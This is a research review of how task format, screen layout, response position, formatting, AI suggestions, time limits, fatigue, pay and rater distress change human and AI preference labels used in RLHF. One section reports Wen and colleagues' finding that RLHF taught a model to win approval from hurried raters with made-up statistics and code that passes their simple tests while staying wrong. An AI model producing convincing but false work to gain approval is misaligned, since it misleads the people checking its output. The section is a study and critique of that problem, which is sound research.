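In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) avoided differences between raters by having the same people score responses one at a time and compare them in pairs. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset and recruited 33 raters from a graduate computer science course. Each rater scored 80 responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time and in a different order, compared the same responses in 40 pairs. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately did not define it.

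Raters gave exactly the same verdict in both formats for 60% of pairs and picked opposite winners for 12%. Two different raters who both made direct comparisons gave the same verdict 59% of the time. Verdicts therefore differed about as often when the format changed as when the rater changed. Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the study can't show how much of the 40% mismatch between formats was ordinary inconsistency.

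The format also changed which pairs were ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if two raters' answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous pairs in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who discards pairs because raters disagree would discard mostly different pairs depending on the format.

Lambert notes that developers usually train on comparisons, partly because they believe comparisons are more reliable than scores. The evidence is mixed. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, raters agreed more when scoring (0.48) than when comparing (0.43), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found the opposite when 15 experts both scored and compared 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings based on comparisons agreed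 at 0.80 and those based on scores at 0.70, on a different measure that also runs from 0 to 1. The advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments in each format. The experts judged named qualities such as brush technique and composition, which may have given them a firmer basis for comparison than an undefined "quality".

The two formats can also agree well once researchers combine many judgments. For one dataset, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and Bradley–Terry scores derived from human comparisons, so the two formats put the items in roughly the same order overall. They can still order individual pairs differently, especially close ones, and preference training usually relies on one label per pair.

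### Five layouts for the same tweets

Raters may also answer the same questions differently when they are arranged differently on screen. The best evidence comes from people labeling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. In a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues, raters who answered about hate speech first, on its own screen, found it in 46.6% of tweets. The figure was 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first, and 41.3% when both questions shared a screen.

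In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) followed this with a larger experiment and also trained models on the labels. They recruited 917 raters in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts, all with the same definitions and examples. Each layout covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three sets of labels per tweet, for 44,900 sets in total.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
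|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Because the assignment was random and the tweets were identical, the layouts caused these differences. The highest hate-speech rate is a quarter higher than the lowest. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

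The experiment does not show why the single screen had this effect. Raters could tick both labels, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Seeing the labels together may also have led raters to exaggerate the difference between them. The hate-speech button always came first, and Kern and colleagues say they should have included a version with the buttons reversed. Order and fatigue may have contributed to the results for the two layouts where raters went through all their tweets twice.

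Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. On test labels from all five layouts, the models scored from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at detecting offensive language.

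Training reduced some differences between layouts more than others. For offensive language, labels from the four multi-screen layouts agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74, again on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The predictions of models trained on those labels agreed at 0.86 to 0.90, as one would expect if much of the disagreement was random error, which training averages out. The single-screen labels agreed with the others at 0.63 to 0.66, and the model trained on them agreed with the other models at only 0.68 to 0.75, so much of that layout's difference was apparently systematic.

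The models did not each do best on test labels from their own layout, so they had not learned rules that worked only for that layout. The choice of test labels mattered more. On single-screen test labels, for example, every model tended to score below average for offensive language and above average for hate speech. A developer who collects training and test labels with one layout can therefore get a misleadingly high or low score that has little to do with the model. Testing on another layout would not reliably reveal skewed training labels, since a model trained on them may lose no accuracy when the layout changes.

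These results may not fully apply to RLHF, because the raters judged single tweets rather than pairs of responses, and BERT is far smaller than current language models. But preference tasks often put several questions on one screen. Dsouza and Kovatchev note that the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT judged responses on 12 qualities, including toxicity. A question about toxicity could plausibly affect the overall rating next to it, much as the two labels seem to have affected each other.

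### The same test with current models

Kern and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew whether large language models were also sensitive to task layout. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested this on the same 3,000 tweets with seven models, including GPT-5.4. They kept the definitions fixed and compared 12 designs, which varied whether a model gave the two labels together or separately and in which order, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Every model labeled every tweet three times under each design, so differences between designs can't come from differences in tweets or models.

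The median agreement between a model's labels was 0.91 when it repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. For offensive language, the margin of error from sampling 3,000 tweets is about 1.5 percentage points either way, and including the variation between designs raises it to about 11. Asking for a confidence score raised the offensive-language rate by 2.3 points on average.

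The models' labels varied more with layout than people's had. Across the designs without confidence scores, the hate-speech rate had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 2.7 points across the five human layouts, although the two sets of layouts were not identical. Reiter and colleagues did not train new models on these labels, so the 2023 experiment remains the evidence on how layout affects a trained classifier. Its results may not carry over to current models.

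A pilot study with human raters would poorly predict how task layout affects AI judges. Asking for the hate-speech and offensive-language labels together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7. Batching tweets raised the hate-speech rate in three models and lowered it in four. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge, or one AI judge with another, would therefore have to test the layout again.

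## What is shown alongside the item: order, formatting and AI suggestions

Rearranging the questions on a screen changed how people labeled the same tweets. People rating AI responses also see each one in a particular position, with formatting such as lists and bold type, and they may see an AI system's opinion beside it. Position affects people only slightly, and developers can easily cancel its effect. An AI suggestion can have a much larger effect, and it pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction.

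### Left, right and what came before

A rater may read the first response most attentively but remember the last one best when choosing. These tendencies work against each other, so it is hard to predict which position will have the advantage.

The clearest evidence that order affects rankings comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 participants from the PRISM dataset back for an experiment. Each person talked with four models in four panels and then ranked them. The researchers assigned models to panels at random, so each panel would have ranked first about 25% of the time if position had no effect. Panels A to D ranked first 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Only the last panel had a significant advantage, with 1.19 times the first panel's odds of winning. That is a bonus of about 0.17 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to turn an even choice between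 two responses into a 54–46 split.

Other data show even less bias, or bias with an unclear cause. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two randomly placed responses almost exactly half the time, while AI judges favored it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters' helpfulness scores for each response show a similar gap (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits that explanation. But raters saw both responses while scoring them, so position could have affected the scores too.

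Random placement removes nearly all the harm from a bias this small. Suppose response A has a true margin of 1.0 and the right-hand side carries a bonus of 0.17. If A appears on each side equally often, raters will choose it 73.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% without the bias. But if one model's responses always appear on the right, collecting more labels won't remove that model's advantage.

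The items a rater has just seen can also affect their labels. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation on data labeling, summarizes a 2024 follow-up to the work on tweets. As raters progressed through the task, they became slightly less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive. They may have grown used to offensive language or become tired, but we can't tell which from the decline alone.

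One rater interviewed for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) described a contrast effect. Raters scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, this rater felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. The researchers did not test this impression.

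The same project offers some indirect evidence from two raters who scored 250 texts again after four months. Their new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores, but at 0.68 with each other. Working through the same batch might have shifted both raters' standards in the same way, but Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of the texts because one rater's first score was far from the others'. Some of those scores were probably flukes, so agreement would have risen on a second attempt anyway.

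The mix of items can also affect raters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters miss more cases of fraud or disease when such cases are rare. Raters who screen chatbot responses for an uncommon kind of harm could plausibly have the same problem.

These findings come from people judging one item at a time. In a side-by-side comparison, a stricter standard would apply to both responses and largely cancel out, like the shifted threshold in the "allow" and "forbid" example. Earlier pairs could still change what a rater looks for. After seeing three confident but false answers, a rater may start checking facts and choose an accurate response over a more charming one.

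### Lists, bold type and length

People tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferred and rejected responses in 49,865 human judgments from Arena.

| Feature | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |
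| Contains bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% |

By these figures, when only one response in a pair had bold type, that response won at least 63% of the time. This minimum (7.6 out of every 12.1 such pairs) assumes that no pair had bold type in both responses, and any that did would make the true figure higher. The same calculation for lists gives at least 55%. Emoji made little difference, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people do not share GPT-4's preference for them.

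Formatting may not have caused these wins, because better models may also use more lists and bold type. Zhang and colleagues created pairs of responses that were identical except for one formatting feature, but tested them only on AI models.

The evidence on length has the same weakness. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing AI judges, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found that the odds that a participant would choose a model's first response were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters, or about one sentence. That corresponds to a margin of 0.45, more than twice the bonus for the last panel. But the researchers did not vary length independently of content, and longer responses often contain more information. They had an AI model grade the conversations from 1 to 10 for specificity, meaning concrete and tailored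 content instead of platitudes. Each extra point was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, even among conversations of similar length. Part of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for useful detail.

Raters can have good reason to prefer a clear layout. Suppose two responses explain how to reset a router, one in a paragraph and the other in a numbered list. A rater may choose the list because it is easier to follow while holding the router, and users will probably agree. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, the layout is part of the response as long as users see it as the rater did. If the users' app shows raw asterisks where the rater saw bold type, the bold type is a condition of asking rather than part of the response.

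Another rater might skim both responses and assume that the list is more accurate because it looks organized. If the list left out a step, the careful rater would probably notice and switch to the paragraph, while the skimmer would still choose the list. Close reading should therefore weaken a preference for lists that comes from skimming, but not a considered one. We can't tell the two apart from Arena's votes, because they don't record how carefully anyone read. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to favor lists in either case.

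### Checking an answer instead of choosing one

A suggested answer changes the rater's task. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* that people first decide whether the suggested label is right and consider other labels only if they reject it. They can therefore accept a doubtful label that they would not have chosen unprompted. Psychologists call this pull toward a starting point anchoring. It would also explain how Lichtenstein and Slovic's students priced their bets.

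AI suggestions can strongly influence people's choices. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with AI-written resumes. Without recommendations, their choices showed little bias. When they saw severely biased recommendations, which the researchers had made up to resemble an AI system's, they followed them about 90% of the time. Choosing a job candidate differs from comparing chatbot responses, but both often require people to weigh qualities without a rule for which matters more.

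Good suggestions can improve labels. In the 2021 study, 21 students labeled German tweets by their stance on Covid-19 restrictions. Students without suggestions matched the experts' labels 71% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.48. In a group that saw suggestions from a model trained on expert labels, the figures were 91% and 0.78.

The suggestions in the test were more accurate than they would usually be. The tweets used to check the students came from the same set of 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, and 97% of the suggestions on them were right. On tweets held back from training, the model had matched the experts only 68% of the time. The students did not accept every suggestion, since that would have given them a score of 97%. But the results are only weak evidence of how they would have handled a model that was often wrong.

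The rise in agreement is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because agreement can overstate quality when several raters have seen the same suggestion (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*). For example, if raters answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, two raters will agree on 58% of items (0.7² + 0.3²). If both then see suggestions that are also right 70% of the time, and each accepts the suggestion without checking on 80% of items, they will agree on 85% of items, although each is still right 70% of the time.

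Taking a majority vote also helps less when raters see the same suggestions. The majority of three raters is right 78% of the time when they work independently, but 71% of the time with shared suggestions, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, agreement between raters, a common check on quality, goes up.

### When people accept a wrong suggestion

*Bias in the Loop* is the largest of these studies of suggestions, with 2,784 participants. Beck and colleagues showed them tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong, and experts had already established the right answers.

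Each person checked ten tables. The experiment randomly varied three conditions:

- whether people who rejected a figure also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received

Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and four of these had wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would score 43%, and someone who rejected them all would score 57%.

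People rejected fewer suggestions when corrections were made more laborious. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as Beck and colleagues had expected, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% against 66%), but there was no change in a regression that adjusted for differences between participants.

The drop in mistaken rejections is the better-supported of the two effects. Beck's dissertation includes an earlier analysis of the same experiment. Among people who were offered no bonus and saw three correct suggestions first, the extra work lowered the odds of rejecting a correct figure by about 21% and raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by about 11%, though chance could easily explain the increase.

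Reluctance to overrule the AI's suggestions prevents some mistakes when most suggestions are right, but it could lower accuracy when most are wrong. A preference task would create this reluctance if raters had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the suggested winner. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and a second group correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more work than accepting it.

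Neither the bonus nor seeing three right or three wrong suggestions at the start had a meaningful effect on later answers. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best on a hard task, or that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. The kinds of errors people missed lend some support to the first explanation. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, which people wouldn't gain by checking again for a bonus.

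Attitudes toward AI did predict performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. In the dissertation's analysis, those whose views were at or above the median in favorability had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure than those below it. Skeptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favorable views, so an ordinary group of crowd workers may lean toward trusting the AI.

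Beck and colleagues call attitudes toward AI the strongest predictor of performance. That seems overstated, because time spent on the task and some differences between ethnic groups had larger coefficients in the earlier analysis. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so people who view AI favorably may share some other trait that makes them less likely to catch errors.

Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment shows what changes people's response to suggestions, but not how much the suggestions changed their answers. Researchers need a group that works without suggestions, as in the hiring experiment, to measure that effect. Such a group is even more important for preference tasks, because they often have no answer key to show which suggestions were wrong.

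## Time, fatigue, incentives and social pressure

Deadlines, tiredness, the terms of pay and the presence of an audience can change which features of a response a rater uses to judge it. Checking a fact or running a program takes minutes, while length, layout and a confident tone are obvious at a glance. A rater who is short of time or energy will probably rely more on the obvious features. Some of the resulting errors will be random, but if raters share a habit of picking whichever response looks more thorough, the errors from that habit would be systematic.

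### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check AI outputs under time limits. For a reading task, they hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork. Each saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to choose an answer, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if not. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

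The raters judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Arena.

| Task and source of reward | Rater errors before RLHF | Rater errors after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
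|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. RLHF barely improved the outputs' correctness, but raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

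Laziness doesn't explain the change. Raters in the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions. Those in the programming task spent slightly longer on post-RLHF outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters could check only part of the evidence. Reading 3,700 words takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so in three minutes they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find in the passage. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In the programming task, raters relied on a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program in a pilot study. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote, and their tangled code made the mistakes harder to find by reading.

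Everyone on the same task had the same time limit, either three or ten minutes, so the study shows that the outputs became harder to judge within that time. It can't show how many errors came from haste, or how many the raters would have caught if they'd had an hour.

This evidence is also weak on what hurried labels do to a trained model. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to imitate their raters' quick checks, but it came from an automatic check of whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Arena's visitors may well vote in a hurry, but nobody compared their votes with slower ones.

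Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the training half of that study. They found that the study's code cut the reading passages so short that, in 86–88% of examples, the model in training could not have worked out the right answer. The reward models did not see the passage. Under these conditions, training could teach a model to sound right without teaching it to be right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages in the Arena version, and also switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

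Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had withheld information deliberately, because people checking answers also see only part of the evidence. That reasoning better justifies withholding it from the reward model than from the model writing the answers, since a developer would normally want the answering model to see the whole passage. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism does not undermine its finding that people with three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers they saw. It is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF would produce answers that mislead people this well.

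### Experiments that vary the time limit

Researchers who vary the time limit have mostly studied how people use AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants assessed pathology samples with AI advice, with and without time pressure. The average weight they gave the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Their confidence hardly changed (3.65 without time pressure, 3.63 with it), so their confidence ratings would not have revealed the shift.

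*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports how often people who start out wrong switch to correct AI advice and how often people who start out right resist wrong advice, because relying more on advice helps only when the advice is good. Time pressure lowered both rates, along with overall accuracy. The paper suggests that stressed participants relied more on the AI, but that should have raised the first rate. Its other explanation, that they were rushing, fits the results better.

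A time limit can also improve judgments. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a topic, with various time limits or none. Workers agreed more with expert judgments when their time was limited, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit may keep people's attention on a simple task, or stop them from talking themselves out of a good first impression.

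*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. The effect on quality is less uniform, and probably depends on whether the rater can find the deciding evidence in time. A rater can see in half a minute that a document is about the wrong subject, but finding a bug in a program takes longer.

There is good experimental evidence that time limits change people's judgments in general. But none of these experiments varied the time people had to compare two chatbot responses, and the size and direction of the effect on preference labels are unknown. A developer could measure both cheaply by randomly assigning raters to two groups and giving them the same pairs with different time limits.

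### What more money buys

Paying people for accuracy can slow them down and still make them less accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their initial decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but the pressure made them use the advice less well and lowered their accuracy.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly reports that people facing higher stakes deliberated for longer and tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. The increase in deference was only a trend, so it is weak evidence that high stakes do harm. Combined with *Bias in the Loop*, where a bonus made no meaningful difference, it is better evidence that money doesn't reliably improve judgment when people can see an AI's advice.

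This is likely because extra effort helps only when raters know how to find the mistake, as the reporting-rule errors in that experiment suggest. Higher pay could still help when raters skim, for example by persuading them to read both responses to the end.

Payment terms can also change the question raters answer. A rater whose pay or future work depends on matching other people's labels has a reason to pick the response she expects them to pick. If everyone expects the others to favor the longer response, agreement will be high even if most of them privately prefer the shorter one. This is an inference from the incentive, not an experimental finding, but it is a reason to check how a developer rewarded its raters before treating their agreement as a sign of quality.

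### Fatigue over a long labeling job

Fatigue should affect ratings much as haste does, because a tired rater also saves effort. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in a dataset of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students who were native speakers labeled the tweets, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. After a training round, they labeled seven batches of 500 between March and May.

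The three students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 by the last two batches. The increase was consistent for two of the students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labeling.

Longer runs of the same label have other possible causes. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. With that mix in random order, an attentive rater would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. If a rater's mix shifted to 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, the average would rise to about 1.85, even if the rater never simply repeated the previous label. The later tweets might have been more neutral, or a tired student might have begun to use "neutral"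 as a default. Run length alone can't separate these explanations.

Labeling speed was not a useful warning sign of disagreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after the pace had leveled off. The students spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

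This matters because researchers use pace to check for fatigue. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. One worked so fast that the researchers considered discarding that rater's labels, but they kept them, partly because the pace stayed steady. The Setswana results suggest that a steady pace is only weak evidence against fatigue. The researchers also ran a more informative check, in which they removed each rater in turn. Leaving out the fast one changed the overall result about as much as leaving out some of the slower ones.

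The best predictor of agreement in the Setswana data was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing gaps between labels to the university calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh stretched toward the end of the semester.

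Near-perfect agreement on 901 tweets should raise suspicion. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute of one another are working through the list at the same pace, and may be in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another but couldn't stop them from talking. If they conferred, the early agreement was too high, and part of the later decline was a return to independent judgment.

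The evidence that fatigue biases labels is suggestive at best. With only three raters, one person's habits can shape the result, and no fresh raters labeled the late batches for comparison. Fatigue, deadline pressure and drift in standards all increased over the same weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. The study also measures agreement, which can fall because raters become careless or because they stop influencing one another. A stronger test would give the same items to some raters early in the job and to others late.

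### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

Raters usually know that they are training an AI, and this can change their answers even when they are rested and unhurried. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this effect with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

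Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes five experiments by Treiman and colleagues, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals gave up money to push it toward fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, had people accept or reject 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. In its second experiment, 127 people expected to face the AI they were training, 107 expected that only others would face it, and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. The two training groups rejected offers of $3 or less at about the same rate, and more often than the control group did. Self-interest therefore can't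 fully explain the extra rejections.

Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

Another problem with the comparison is that the training groups saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their choice on every round, while the control group saw neither. People may act more fairly when they feel watched. The 2023 experiments show that the training instructions as a whole changed behavior, but not how much of the change came from wanting to teach the AI and how much from feeling observed.

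The change also outlasted the training. In the 2024 studies, participants who had trained an AI kept the same pattern when they came back to play again, even after learning that their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, but thinking about what to teach could also have changed the participants' view of which offers were acceptable.

### Distortion or a more considered answer?

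If people think harder when they know that an AI will learn from them, their training answers might be a better guide to their values than their usual answers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) looked for this deliberation in three further experiments. This time the AI was learning to respond to offers that the participants or other people would make later. Participants trying to earn the most money should have accepted low offers, to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept such offers later. Instead, participants rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

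That conclusion assumes that deliberating means maximizing income. A person could think carefully, decide that an AI should not accept unfair treatment, and reject the same offers. The result is good evidence that participants were not calculating how to profit, but weak evidence about how much they thought about the choice. Kool also cautioned in the university's account that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

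As Coyne's roles for raters imply, whether the shift is an error depends on what the developer wants to learn. People who believe they are teaching an AI will give the wrong answer to a developer who wants to predict which offers people accept in daily life. But a developer who asks people to decide how an AI should behave may prefer their answer, because they know what their choice is for. This second case is complicated by the fact that the effect persisted after the teaching stopped, when participants who had rejected offers only to teach the AI should have stopped rejecting them.

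Preference labeling has the same ambiguity. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. A rater may prefer a one-line answer for herself but choose the one with three safety warnings because she thinks an AI should be careful. A developer who treats her label as a measure of usefulness will then overestimate how much users want warnings. The Treiman experiments show that this kind of shift can happen in a bargaining game, but not how large it is when people compare chatbot responses or which responses it favors.

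### Distress and the rater-state hypothesis

Some raters spend their days reading about abuse, violence and self-harm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that this could change which responses they reward. It defines a rater state shift as a systematic and lasting change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-regulation, caused by the conditions of the work. The strain might carry over from safety labeling to preference work, or come from distressing prompts in the preference work itself.

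They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain favor responses that offer immediate sympathy, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's feelings and delay practical suggestions. Suppose a user writes that her brother died last month. One response is four paragraphs of sympathy, while another offers condolences in two sentences and then suggests a support group. If they are right, a rater is more likely to choose the first response when distressed than when calmer.

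Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
- Affected models show the emotional style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation relative to practical suggestions and referrals.
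- On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a formulaic refusal.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for the hypothesis from preference labeling. They cite evidence that content moderators and safety labelers have worked under serious psychological strain, and that mood affects judgment. These findings make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that preference raters experience similar strain or that it changes their labels. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because months of upsetting material might leave some raters numb and impatient with long expressions of sympathy.

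Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The other four concern the behavior of finished models, which has many possible causes. For example, a company may have designed its assistant to be warm or changed its behavior with later instructions. The prediction about trauma and loneliness is especially weak evidence, because almost any sensible assistant would be more sympathetic to a grieving user than to one asking for a train time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare it with a rival account in which warmth rises equally on every topic, which few people would expect.

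If the hypothesis is right, ordinary quality checks could miss the problem, because raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts might shift their judgments in the same direction and still agree with one another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study that would use 200 prompts to measure emotional style at three stages in the training of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The pilot can test whether the measurements work, but not whether distress changes people's labels, because GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new response pairs for that model's preference training. To test the effect of distress, they suggest comparing raters under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions. That experiment would need ethical review because it could retraumatize participants.

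## How the shift enters the reward model and the trained system

A deadline, a screen layout or an AI suggestion can change which response a rater picks, but the preference label records only the pick. A dataset can therefore mix labels made under different conditions without indicating that it does, and the reward model has to fit one margin to all of them.

### What training recovers from mixed labels

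Take a single pair of responses, A and B. Let q be the share of labels that favor A, and m the fitted margin r(A) − r(B). The average loss on the pair is

loss = −q ln sigmoid(m) − (1 − q) ln(1 − sigmoid(m))

Its slope with respect to m is sigmoid(m) − q, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(m) = q. In other words, the best fit reproduces the share of labels that favor A. If a fraction w(c) of the labels comes from context c, where the margin is m(c), that share is an average of the probabilities in the separate contexts:

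q = sum over all contexts c of w(c) × sigmoid(m(c))

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same average for raters in different emotional states.

Suppose A is a careful answer to a tax question, and B is a more confident answer that leaves out an exception. Raters who read calmly favor A by a margin of 0.4, so 59.9% of them prefer it, while raters in a hurry favor B by 0.6, so only 35.4% of them prefer A. If half the labels come from each group, A's share is 47.7% and its fitted margin is −0.09, so the reward model ranks B first.

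More labels only make this result more certain. With 100 labels, A would win a majority about 28% of the time by luck. With 1,000 labels the chance falls to about 6%, and with 10,000 to about one in a million.

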